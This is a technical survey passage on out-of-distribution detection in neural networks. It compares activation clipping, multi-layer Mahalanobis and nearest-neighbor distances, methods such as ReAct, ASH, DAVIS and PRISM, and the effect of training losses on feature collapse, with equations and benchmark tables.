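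With the plain distance, the chosen $\beta$ beat both fixed settings on 7 of the 12 networks. Most of its average advantage over full normalization came from the two augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It was 2.9 points better on each, mainly because full normalization hurts detection on these networks. On the other ten, choosing $\beta$ gained only about 0.2 points on average.

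## Does clipping large activations help a distance detector?

Activation truncation, or clipping, lowers only an input's largest features, whereas L2 normalization scales all of them by the same factor. Clipping was designed for output-based scores, where a few very large activations can make an outlier look familiar. In a distance detector, the same activations may be what reveals the outlier, so clipping could make it harder to detect.

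### ReAct and ASH

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, replaced each penultimate feature $f_i$ with

$$\bar{f}_i = \min(f_i, c)$$

and passed the result through the final layer, which gives new logits and a new energy score. The ceiling $c$ is the same for every feature. They set it at the 90th percentile of the training activations, so about one activation in ten exceeds it on familiar images.

Clipping cut the energy score's average FPR95 over four outlier sets from 58.41% to 31.43% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This was the best result among post-hoc detectors at the time. Clipping helped less with softmax confidence (66.95% to 58.28%) and with energy on CIFAR-10 (35.60% to 32.91%).

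Performance depends heavily on the ceiling. On the ImageNet network, FPR95 was 44.57% with a ceiling at the 99th percentile, 41.51% at the 80th, and 74.62% at the 65th, which is much worse than without clipping. Sun, Guo and Li chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they needed no real outliers. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a system can avoid this by classifying accepted images from their unclipped features.

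ASH (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022, *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*) sets most of an image's activations to zero, often the smallest 90%. It works on one image at a time and needs no training statistics. One version, ASH-S, then multiplies the remaining activations by $\exp(s_1/s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the activations before and after pruning. The factor is about 3.5 if the surviving activations held 80% of the total, and about 7.4 if they held half. Images whose activation is concentrated in a few units get a smaller factor, so ASH-S penalizes much the same pattern as ReAct, although it enlarges activations where ReAct caps them. On the ResNet-50, ASH-S had an FPR95 of 22.80%, compared with 50.32% for pruning without rescaling.

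### Why outliers produce large activations

Sun, Guo and Li averaged each unit's activation over many images. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet images but varied widely for iNaturalist images, with sharp peaks in some units.

To show why a ceiling helps, they modeled an activation as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values set to zero. Clipping lowers its average by

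$$\sigma\,\phi(a) - (c - \mu)(1 - \Phi(a)), \qquad a = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the reduction is about 0.04 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.20 for $\sigma = 1$. Activations that vary more lose more, and a skew toward large values increases the loss further. Outliers have both properties, so clipping tends to lower their logits more than those of familiar images.

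Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, traces the peaks partly to batch normalization. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated on the training data, then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose a unit has a training mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If its activations on outliers average 4, their average after normalization, before the scale and shift, is (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4, and few training activations are that far above the mean.

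As a check, Sun recomputed the batch statistics on the outliers. The peaks disappeared, and the energy score's AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This method can't be used as a detector, because it requires a batch of inputs already known to be outliers.

Batch normalization is not the only cause, however. Networks trained with weight or group normalization instead had similar peaks, and ReAct lowered their FPR95 too, from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalization and from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalization.

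### How clipping can hide an outlier

Suppose the training features are (1, 1, 1, 1) and an outlier has features (1, 1, 1, 9). Suppose also that the largest logit is the sum of the features, and that clipping caps each feature at 2.

| Features | Largest logit | Euclidean distance from training features | Squared distance after L2 normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
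| Outlier, (1, 1, 1, 9) | 12 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Outlier after clipping, (1, 1, 1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 0.11 |

Before clipping, the outlier's logit is three times that of the training features, so the energy score wrongly ranks it as more familiar. Clipping removes most of this error. If the outlier's other three features were 0.5 instead of 1, its clipped logit would be 3.5, and the energy score would correctly rank it as less familiar.

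The out-of-distribution input was already farther from the training data, and clipping removes nearly all of that distance. The effect on a Mahalanobis distance can be larger. If the fourth feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no correlation with the others, its contribution to the squared distance falls from 256 to 4. Refitting the covariance to clipped training features would restore some of the lost distance, since clipping also reduces the training variance.

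Clipping can help a distance detector when familiar images have large activations too. For example, a new familiar image might have features (1, 1, 1, 6), where the 6 is a large activation of the kind that many training images have in one unit or another. An outlier at (2, 2, 0, 0) differs from the reference point (1, 1, 1, 1) by 1 in every feature. The familiar image is at distance 5 from that point and the outlier is at distance 2, so the detector wrongly ranks the familiar image as more unusual. A ceiling of 2 reduces the noise in the familiar image and leaves the outlier unchanged, so the distances become 1 and 2 and the outlier is correctly ranked as more unusual.

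The order of clipping and normalizing also matters. Without clipping, normalization gives these two inputs squared distances of 0.56 and 0.59, which are hard to tell apart. The burst dominates the length of the familiar image's vector, so dividing by that length shrinks the image's three ordinary features. Clipping first prevents this and gives squared distances of 0.11 and 0.59.

If normalization comes first, each training feature becomes 0.5, and a ceiling at twice that value is 1. No feature of a unit-length vector can exceed 1, so clipping does nothing. The familiar image keeps its misleading distance, but the outlier at (1, 1, 1, 9) keeps its full distance of 0.69. A lower ceiling would clip some features, but the vectors would no longer have equal lengths.

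### Tests with nearest neighbors

Direct tests of clipping activations before computing a distance seem to be rare. Sun reports one on the contrastively trained ImageNet ResNet-50 from the nearest-neighbor experiments, where clipping lowered the nearest-neighbor score's average FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45% and raised AUROC from 90.91% to 93.76%.

That is a large gain, so clipping doesn't always destroy a distance detector's signal. Clipping more likely helped by bringing familiar images closer to their own neighbors, as in the example with the burst, than by suppressing outliers' excessive activations, which is the explanation offered. That explanation fits output-based scores better, because suppressing those activations should, if anything, bring outliers closer to the training data. Sun gives only averages over the outlier sets and does not say whether clipping came before normalization,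 so the result can't confirm that familiar images moved closer to their neighbors.

There is even less evidence on whether clipping helps the Mahalanobis distance. Sun, Guo and Li call it less compatible with ReAct because it uses features instead of the network's output, and they leave it out of their comparison of scores with and without clipping.

Another option is to reshape activations for one score and compute the distance separately. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines two such components. Its activation-shaping component did well on plants and scenes but lagged on Textures, where the distance component compensated. Together, they had an FPR95 4.91 points lower than that of SCALE, a method related to ASH that rescales activations without pruning them. Simply combining SCALE with NNGuide's neighbor similarity did not work as well.

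### Transfer to newer networks

The ResNet-50 results of 2021 and 2022 did not carry over to the 44 ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein tested. Clipping lowered the energy score's mean FPR95 only from 53.0% to 51.0%, and ASH-S had a mean FPR95 of 90.7%.

| Network (FPR95) | Energy | Energy with ReAct | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 95.9% | 99.4% | 80.3% |
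| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 99.6% | 80.2% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 74.2% | 57.4% | 99.2% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 35.5% | 30.9% | 77.0% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 80.5% | 89.3% | 78.4% |
| Average of 44 networks | 53.0% | 51.0% | 90.7% |

ReAct's effect varied considerably between networks, though its average gain was small. It improved energy on 32 of the 44 networks, by more than 12 points on each of three EfficientNets, but made it about 17 points worse on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. ASH-S improved on energy for only five networks. On 25 networks, it accepted more than 95% of the outliers, which is worse than chance.

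The failures extend beyond transformers to the ordinary ResNet-50 in this test. It has the same architecture as the network behind ReAct's best-known results, but it classifies better (80.9% accuracy against about 75%), and the energy score already fails on it before any clipping. The training recipe is probably the cause.

These methods are poorly suited to transformer features. In a ResNet, the penultimate features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and a small value means that a pattern is mostly absent. In many transformers, and in ConvNeXt, the features have passed through layer normalization and can have either sign. ReAct limits large positive values but not large negative ones. ASH sets strongly negative values to zero along with the unimportant ones, and positive and negative values can cancel in the sums it uses for rescaling. For features (−3, −1, 1, 3),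 the sum before pruning is zero, so the rescaling factor is 1 whichever values survive. Layer normalization also uses each input's own mean and variance, so the mismatch that Sun describes for batch normalization does not arise in the same way.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, likewise blame layer normalization and two smooth replacements for ReLU, GELU and SiLU. But the activation function probably isn't the cause by itself. In their own experiments on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, ReAct had an FPR95 of 59.4% with ReLU, 59.9% with SiLU and 59.1% with GELU, and ASH-S did about equally well with all three. Layer normalization can't be the whole explanation either, because ASH-S also failed on EfficientNet-B0, which uses batch normalization, with an FPR95 of 98.96%.

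Pruning the final layer's weights is no safer than clipping activations. In *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), DICE, which prunes these weights, did worse than softmax confidence on a network called MLP-B, averaging 89.68% compared with 69.84% (lower is better).

### What averaging leaves out

Before the penultimate layer, a convolutional network has a small map of activations for each channel, 7 by 7 in a ResNet-50. Average pooling replaces each map with its mean. A channel with an activation of 1 at all 49 positions becomes a feature of 1, and so does a channel with 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere. Pooling discards their largest activations, 1 and 49, and their standard deviations, 0 and about 6.9.

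DAVIS puts one of these quantities back. It either replaces each feature with the channel's largest activation or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

$$f_i^{\text{new}} = \mu_i + \gamma\sigma_i$$

Any detector can then use the new features. Hassan and colleagues used noisy copies of familiar images to choose $\gamma$, and settled on 0.5 for older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and 2 for newer ones. The average FPR95 with nearest-neighbor scoring on ImageNet was as follows.

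| Network | Outlier sets | Mean only | Mean plus spread | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | five far-OOD sets | 69.14% | 37.17% | 66.67% |
| Swin-B | three near-OOD sets | 83.39% | 58.99% | 77.78% |
| ConvNeXt-B | five far-OOD sets | 67.21% | 39.43% | 80.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | three near-OOD sets | 84.09% | 70.59% | 92.14% |

Adding the spread helped greatly in all four cases, so average pooling discards information that a distance detector can use. But restoring lost information is not enough by itself. Pooling also loses the maximum, and using it helped little on Swin-B and hurt on ConvNeXt-B. The median and entropy of each channel did even worse.

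On CIFAR networks, the maximum activation separated familiar images from outliers well, because it was higher for familiar images. ReAct treats large activations as harmful, but clipping every maximum to the same ceiling would remove this difference.

A second method leaves the features alone and adjusts the score. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, take one statistic $s_i$ from each channel (its mean, standard deviation or maximum), clip it and add up the results:

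$$g(x) = \sum_i \min(s_i, c)$$

Catalyst then multiplies the detection score by $g(x)$. Clipping affects only this factor, so a distance computed from the original features keeps the outlier's signal. When the statistic is the mean, $g(x)$ is the sum of the features after ReAct, a measure of their overall size. In that form, Catalyst restores the kind of information that L2 normalization removes, while limiting how much any one feature can contribute.

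| Nearest-neighbor FPR95 | No factor | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.05% | 31.11% | 39.85% | 39.60% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 74.01% | 43.55% | 48.35% | 48.89% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 66.81% | 52.77% | 38.28% | 37.52% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 31.02% | 25.54% | 16.87% | 15.62% |

On ImageNet the mean worked best. Average pooling preserves the mean, so most of the gain must come from using the size of the features as extra evidence rather than from recovering information that pooling discarded. On the CIFAR networks the maximum and standard deviation did much better than the mean, so the discarded information seems to matter there.

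DAVIS works only on networks that average over positions, which excludes vision transformers that classify from a single special token. Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst only on convolutional networks, and it was only marginally better than SCALE at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Neither paper reports results for the Mahalanobis distance. Both leave it out partly because of the computation it requires, although the detector has to invert the covariance matrix only once.

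## Which layers give the most useful distances?

Most of the distances described so far use the penultimate layer, but a detector can compute class means and a covariance matrix from any layer's activations. The choice matters because different layers keep different information about the input.

### What changes with depth

The first layers of an image network respond to small patches of the picture, so their activations reflect edges, colors, fine texture and noise. Later layers combine these into object parts and then whole objects. Training favors keeping information in the last layers only if it helps separate the classes.

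A blurred photograph of a dog should stand out in the early layers, where blur weakens the edges, and look ordinary in the late layers, whose features still indicate a dog. A sharp photograph of an unknown animal has ordinary edges and colors, so it should stand out only in the late layers.

For the Mahalanobis distance, however, a layer can't hide a difference just by shrinking it. Suppose the next layer computes $f' = Af + b$ with an invertible matrix $A$. The class mean becomes $A\mu_c + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so

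$$D_c' = (f - \mu_c)^\top A^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A (f - \mu_c) = D_c$$

A difference weakens only where the network discards information, for example when ReLU sets activations to zero, or where a layer adds features that carry no information about the outliers and so add only noise to the distance.

Experiments only partly support the expectation. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) computed an energy score from each layer's activations in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The best layers for detecting new classes were mostly late, but early layers did well at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Some layers gave outliers lower energy instead of higher, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction worked, so their figures are optimistic.

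*Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) tested several distances, including the Mahalanobis distance, on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The outliers were noise, blurred images, badly cropped images and textures. The second-last block had the best median result for every distance. Early layers were generally the worst, even though most of these outliers are changes in image quality, which early layers should detect well. Only the cropped images, which had black padding, were easiest to detect in the first block.

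### From activation maps to vectors

A convolutional layer has far too many activations for a covariance matrix. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 activations, and their covariance matrix would have about 2.1 billion distinct entries. Lee and colleagues therefore average each channel over its positions, which leaves 64 features and a covariance matrix with 2,080 distinct entries.

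Averaging each channel over spatial positions discards location and dilutes local changes. If an object covers 5% of the positions and raises a channel's activation by 10 there, the channel's average rises by only 0.5.

Averaging the features before or after ReLU also affects detection. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) measured the distance after every operation in a ResNet-18. AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalization just before it.

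A likely reason is that convolution and batch normalization are linear once training is over. Apart from effects at the image border, the averages after them are a linear mixture of the averages before them. ReLU is nonlinear, so the averages after it can differ even when the averages before it are the same. Suppose an edge filter responds with 3, −3, 3 and −3 at four positions in a sharp image, and with 1, −1, 1 and −1 in a blurred copy. Both averages are zero before ReLU. After ReLU they are 1.5 and 0.5, which distinguishes the blurred copy from the sharp image.

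### The layer ensemble of 2018

Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance at the end of each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC varied with both the block and the outlier set. On LSUN and TinyImageNet, early blocks often did better than the last one.

This is surprising because both sets contain new kinds of scene or object, which late layers should detect best. But Lee and colleagues had shrunk these images to 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking can leave traces in the fine texture, and the early blocks may have detected those traces rather than the images' contents.

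To use all the blocks, they combined the distances $S_\ell$ from the different layers $\ell$ in a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-a_0 - \sum_\ell a_\ell S_\ell(x)\right)}$$

Fitting finds the weights $a_\ell$ that make the correct labels most probable on a validation set of in-distribution images and outliers. A layer whose distances don't help separate the two groups gets a weight near zero, so it should do little harm.

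On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, combining layers raised the share of SVHN images detected from 54.51% to 91.45% without input preprocessing. This gain depends on weights fitted to SVHN images.

### Weights that fit only one kind of outlier

Weights fitted to one kind of outlier may work poorly on another. Suppose two layers give independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, and one kind of outlier raises the first score by 3 while another kind raises the second by 3. Weights fitted to the first kind ignore the second layer, so AUROC is 98% for the first kind and 50% for the second. Equal weights give 93% for both. But with ten such layers and an outlier that raises only one score by 3, equal weights would give only about 75%.

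Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays to tell two heart and lung conditions apart, then pasted a gray square or a white ring onto held-out scans. The two shapes were easiest to detect at different depths, and the layer weights that worked best for one made the other harder to detect.

They then ran two tests with real changes. For the first, they labeled half of the frontal scans in a public collection by hand and trained networks to recognize fluid around the lungs in scans without medical devices. They used scans showing a pacemaker as outliers. For the second, they trained on scans of men and used scans of women as outliers.

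| Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Pacemakers | Scans of women |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Several layers, equal weights | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Several layers without the last, equal weights | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single layer, chosen using the outliers | 75.1% | 72.2% |

At the last hidden layer, the distance did slightly worse than softmax confidence, which scored 58.4% and 57.0%. The distance worked best after operation 51 for pacemakers and operation 44 for scans of women. Both are in the second half of the network, so the best layers were late but not last, as in Sjögren and Trygg's experiments.

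*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) fitted the weights of the 2018 ensemble to one outlier set at a time. Early blocks received the most weight for some tissue slides, middle blocks for surgical video and late blocks for ImageNet-1K. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, which are both near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

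Results for the fitted ensemble also vary between studies. Guglielmo and Masana report a near-OOD AUROC of 60.43% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, while Krumpl and colleagues report about 85% for the same architecture and outlier sets. Differences in calibration or implementation may explain the gap.

### Avoiding weights fitted to real outliers

Equal weights, the simplest alternative, did better than the last hidden layer in both X-ray tests but worse than the best single layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas added the raw distances, so a layer with large values could dominate the sum. This may be why removing the last layer helped so much.

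Their own method splits the network into four branches at the points where the feature maps shrink. Within each branch, it standardizes the distance at each layer by subtracting the average training distance and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds the results. On pacemakers, the deepest branch had an AUROC of 76.1%, slightly better than the best single layer.

Keeping four separate detectors avoids weighting the branches against each other, because an input counts as an outlier if any of the four rejects it. With one threshold per branch, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% on the two X-ray tasks together, compared with 68.1% for fitted weights and 67.6% for equal weights. However, Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the thresholds using the outliers, so this result is an upper bound.

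Another option is to fit the weights on synthetic outliers. Lee and colleagues replaced real outliers with adversarial examples, which made detection much worse on their CIFAR-100 ResNet. On a DenseNet trained on the same data, the switch left detection of LSUN at 91.4% and raised detection of TinyImageNet from 86.6% to 87.2%, but lowered detection of SVHN from 82.5% to 62.2%. Whether synthetic outliers are good enough therefore depends on both the network and the outliers to be detected.

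Combining layers without outliers can also give worse results than using a single layer. Guglielmo and Masana put the energies from all layers into one vector and scored it by nearest-neighbor distance. This gave a near-OOD AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary energy from the logits. A single hidden layer chosen with knowledge of each outlier set reached 90.3%, so the layers held useful information that this combination did not capture.

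### One feature space for all layers

Krumpl and colleagues avoid weighting layer scores by joining the features before computing any distance. Their method, PRISM (Projected Representation with Intermediate-layer Subspace Modeling), takes the output of each of the four stages of a convolutional network, or of every second block of a standard vision transformer. It averages each output over its positions, divides the resulting vector by its length, and joins the vectors end to end:

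$$z(x) = \left[\frac{z_1(x)}{\lVert z_1(x) \rVert}, \ldots, \frac{z_L(x)}{\lVert z_L(x) \rVert}\right]$$

Dividing by length stops a layer with large activations from dominating. For a ResNet-50, $z$ has 3,840 entries. PRISM subtracts the overall training mean $m$ and projects the result onto the 512 directions with the most variance, which gives a shorter vector $u(x)$. It then computes an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on $u$, with class means and a tied covariance, and multiplies it by the squared length of what the projection left out:

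$$S(x) = \min_c D_c(u(x)) \cdot \left(\lVert z(x) - m \rVert^2 - \lVert u(x) \rVert^2\right)$$

The second factor is a residual like ViM's, but it covers several layers. Multiplying the two factors removes the need for a relative weight, because rescaling either one leaves the ranking unchanged. However, a low value of one factor can cancel a high value of the other, so an outlier with twice the usual distance but half the usual residual gets an ordinary score.

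The table compares PRISM with the normalized Mahalanobis distance of Müller and Hein, which uses only the penultimate layer, and with the 2018 ensemble, whose weights Krumpl and colleagues fitted on real outliers. The averages include some outliers that look very easy to detect, such as handwritten digits for ImageNet-1K.

| In-distribution data (AUROC) | Penultimate layer, normalized | Ensemble fitted on outliers | PRISM |
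|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.08% | 91.79% | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.53% | 78.24% | 86.62% |
| ImageNet-1K | 89.88% | 54.41% | 89.96% |
| Tissue slides | 80.72% | 96.87% | 91.99% |
| Surgical video | 71.69% | 98.49% | 92.60% |
| Brain scans | 99.88% | 99.89% | 99.98% |
| Industrial images, four tasks | 96.12% | 93.81% | 96.56% |

PRISM gains most on tissue slides and surgical video, and almost nothing on ImageNet-1K. This fits the expectation about depth, since the near-OOD tissue slides differ in how laboratories acquired them, while the ImageNet outliers mostly show new kinds of objects. The fitted ensemble does even better on the tissue slides and surgical video but is close to chance on ImageNet-1K.

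Joining the layers accounts for much of the improvement. Averaged over the large benchmarks, the Mahalanobis part of PRISM alone reached an AUROC of 92.19%, compared with 88.37% for the normalized distance on the penultimate layer. The residual alone reached 88.64%, and their product reached 93.47%. Changing the number of directions from 512 to 128 or 768 lowered the product's AUROC by less than half a percentage point.

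PRISM can do worse than a single-layer detector on difficult near-OOD inputs. With a ResNet-50 on SSB-hard, its AUROC was 68.82%, against 75.47% for the relative Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate layer. The early features probably add noise when only the object's class distinguishes an outlier.

### Why most detectors use only the penultimate layer

Every classifier has a penultimate layer, and using it alone gives a single feature vector and leaves no layer weights to tune. This simplicity was an advantage after the 2018 tuning was criticized. The popular benchmarks also favor this layer, because they define outliers by class and consist mostly of natural photographs.

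Using the last layer is often reasonable on such images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) applied the final classification step to intermediate layers of seven kinds of vision model, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution set. Confidence scores from a single intermediate layer rarely worked better than those from the last layer. Averaging the scores of several layers consistently helped CLIP but hardly changed the results for vision transformers trained with labels. These results may not hold for distances, since the paper tested confidence scores.

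The usual choice of layer can perform much worse when image quality or acquisition changes. Its AUROC was 18 points lower than the best layer's on the pacemaker scans, and about 21 points lower than PRISM's on surgical video.

### Transformers and text encoders

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches and feeds the final classifier. A detector can compute distances from the class token or the average of the patch tokens.

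The class token is the natural choice at the last layer if the classifier uses it, but a poor choice near the input. Before the first block, it is the same for every image, so it has no variance and there is no distance to measure. Averaged tokens describe the image at every depth, which suits a method like PRISM, but they dilute local changes. With 196 patches, a change in one patch moves the average by only 1/196 as much. Few studies seem to compare the two choices directly for distance detectors.

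Text encoders such as BERT have the same number of features at every layer, so one can average or concatenate the layers directly. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, using three encoders fine-tuned to classify reviews, news topics and questions. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with a data depth, which projects the features onto random directions and measures how close the input is to the middle of the training data along each one.

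| Features (AUROC) | Mahalanobis | Data depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| All layers joined | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| All layers averaged | 81.2% | 97.0% |

The other layers hold useful information, but the Mahalanobis distance did not benefit from it. Colombo and colleagues suggest that combined layers are too far from Gaussian. Joining twelve layers of 768 features gives 9,216 features, and errors in estimating their covariance could explain part of the resulting loss. They can't explain the larger loss from averaging, which keeps the number of features at 768. PRISM joins layers successfully, but it first normalizes each one and reduces the total to 512 directions.

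*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) combines scores instead of features. It computes a Mahalanobis distance at each layer and treats the distances as a feature vector. An isolation forest then judges whether that vector is unusual for the training data by measuring how few random splits separate it from the others. Over more than 180 pairs of text datasets, average AUROC was 0.92 for the last layer, 0.74 for the mean of the distances over all layers, and 0.94 for the isolation forest. The forest needs no outliers, and it can detect an unusual pattern across layers that a mean would obscure.

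### Choosing layers without outliers

Meza De la Jara and colleagues offer an automatic rule for choosing layers, but it is untested for distances. For each candidate set of layers, they average the confidence scores and make a histogram of the averages on in-distribution images. They then choose the set whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores. For one CLIP model, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.27% to 30.70%, though on one set of scenes FPR95 rose from 37.41% to 45.58%. The rule would also favor a score that is the same for every input, which has zero entropy but detects nothing.

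A more cautious procedure follows from the evidence on distances:

1. Start with the penultimate layer if the expected outliers are new kinds of object in otherwise similar images. Add earlier layers if cameras, scanners, image quality or foreign objects may change.
2. Fix the layers in advance, such as the end of each stage. In a convolutional network, average the maps after ReLU. In a transformer, average the tokens at regularly spaced blocks.
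3. Normalize each layer's vector, then join the layers and reduce their dimension, as PRISM does. If separate detectors are preferable, set their thresholds on held-out in-distribution images. With four detectors, letting each reject 1.25% of those images keeps the total at or below 5%.
4. Test the result on altered in-distribution images, for example with blur, noise or pasted shapes. Use these tests to find failures, not to fit layer weights.

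Of these steps, joining normalized layers has the best evidence, with gains in several kinds of imaging under one fixed configuration, but that evidence comes from a single paper. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested separate detectors only with thresholds chosen on outliers, so the 1.25% rule limits false alarms but does not guarantee good detection. Their tests with pasted shapes correctly showed that the last hidden layer was a poor choice for the real X-ray tasks. The tests did not show which layer was best, and the best layer differed even between the two shapes.

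## How do the training loss and feature collapse affect distances?

Choosing a better layer helps only if some layer still captures how an outlier differs from the training data. That depends on how the network was trained, because a classification loss encourages only features that separate the training classes.

### A property the network has no reason to keep

*Beyond the Class Subspace* illustrates this with a linear network. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an input is $x = ya + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to class. The network computes features $Ax$ and a score $w^\top A x$, and training minimizes

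$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + \exp(-y\,w^\top A x))\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert A \rVert^2\right)$$

The second term penalizes large weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the penalty without improving classification, so the best $A$ maps those directions to zero. If an outlier differs from a training input by a vector $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$. The two inputs therefore have the same features, and no distance computed from those features can separate them.

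The paper's theorem extends the idea to deep networks trained on a single domain, such as microscope slides of tissue. Slides in every class share the same scanner, colors and texture, so these properties don't help separate the classes, although they distinguish a slide from a satellite photograph.

Take the class subspace to be the $C-1$ or so directions in which the training features vary most. Let $\tau^2$ bound the average squared length of the features outside it, and let $\epsilon$ measure how much outliers differ from familiar inputs inside it. For nearest-neighbor scores, the theorem states that

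$$W_1(S_{\text{in}}, S_{\text{out}}) \leq \epsilon + 4\tau^2$$

where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one would have to shift the scores of one group to match those of the other. If both terms are small, outliers and familiar inputs get nearly the same scores.

The proof requires outliers to have little length outside the subspace too, but this condition is missing from the theorem. The proof also mixes squared and ordinary distances, which makes the last term too small. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, familiar inputs score 0, and each outlier has the same component inside the subspace as some training input but differs from it by 0.1 outside the subspace. The scores then differ by 0.1, although the bound on the difference is only 0.04.

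A bigger limitation is that detection can be good even when scores are similar. In this example every outlier scores higher than every familiar input, so AUROC is 100%. The Mahalanobis distance can also enlarge small differences by dividing them by small variances. The paper's response is that adding a constant $\lambda$ to the covariance caps the contribution of these differences at about $\tau^2/\lambda$, but the cap matters only if $\lambda$ is not much smaller than $\tau^2$.

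### Tests on single-domain images

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on eight datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, clothing and food. The near-OOD inputs were held-out classes from the same dataset, and the far-OOD inputs were unrelated images, such as house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

On six of the eight datasets, the features had collapsed to about as many directions as there were classes. The measure of collapse is the effective rank, which equals $m$ when $m$ directions share the variance equally. For colon tissue, with six training classes, the effective rank was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048, and variation within classes made up only 0.9% of the total variance. Photographs of rocks vary much more within a class, and their effective rank was 308 with five classes.

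The collapse was incomplete, however. On those six datasets, outliers had more length outside the class subspace than familiar inputs in 28 of 30 training splits. A detector that gives weight to low-variance directions can use this difference, which may explain why the Mahalanobis distance did best on far-OOD inputs. The table follows the OpenOOD convention and gives the share of familiar images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of outliers, so lower values are better.

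| Training | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, neighbors | Far-OOD, Mahalanobis | Near-OOD, neighbors | Near-OOD, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.3% | 35.0% | 25.6% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | – | 44.4% | 32.0% | 64.7% | 80.8% |
| Teacher-guided | 42.2% | 22.7% | 13.9% | 68.4% | 59.1% |

The paper's remedy is teacher-guided training. The teacher is DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels on varied images. The method takes DINOv2's features and removes the directions that separate the class means. An extra output of the classifier is trained to predict what remains, so the classifier's features must retain some information unrelated to class. The teacher and the extra output are not needed after training.

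The improvement supports the claim that ordinary training discards useful information. But the degree of collapse did not predict which datasets would be difficult. In the far-OOD tests with ordinary training, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejected 12.7% of colon images and 6.3% of clothing images, much less than average, although the features of both networks had collapsed severely. It wrongly rejected 52.2% of food images, and the features of that network had collapsed about as much.

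### Contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training changes the loss so that it acts on distances directly. It scales each feature vector to length one, which places it on a sphere, then pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. For image $i$ in a batch, with $P(i)$ the other images of its class, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p / T)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i^\top z_a / T)}$$

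The product $z_i^\top z_p$ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two images, and the temperature $T$ sets how sensitive the loss is to it. Suppose $T = 0.1$ and the batch contains one other image of the same class as image $i$, at a cosine of 0.9, and one image of another class, at 0.8. The loss is 0.31. Moving the image from the other class to a cosine of 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.02.

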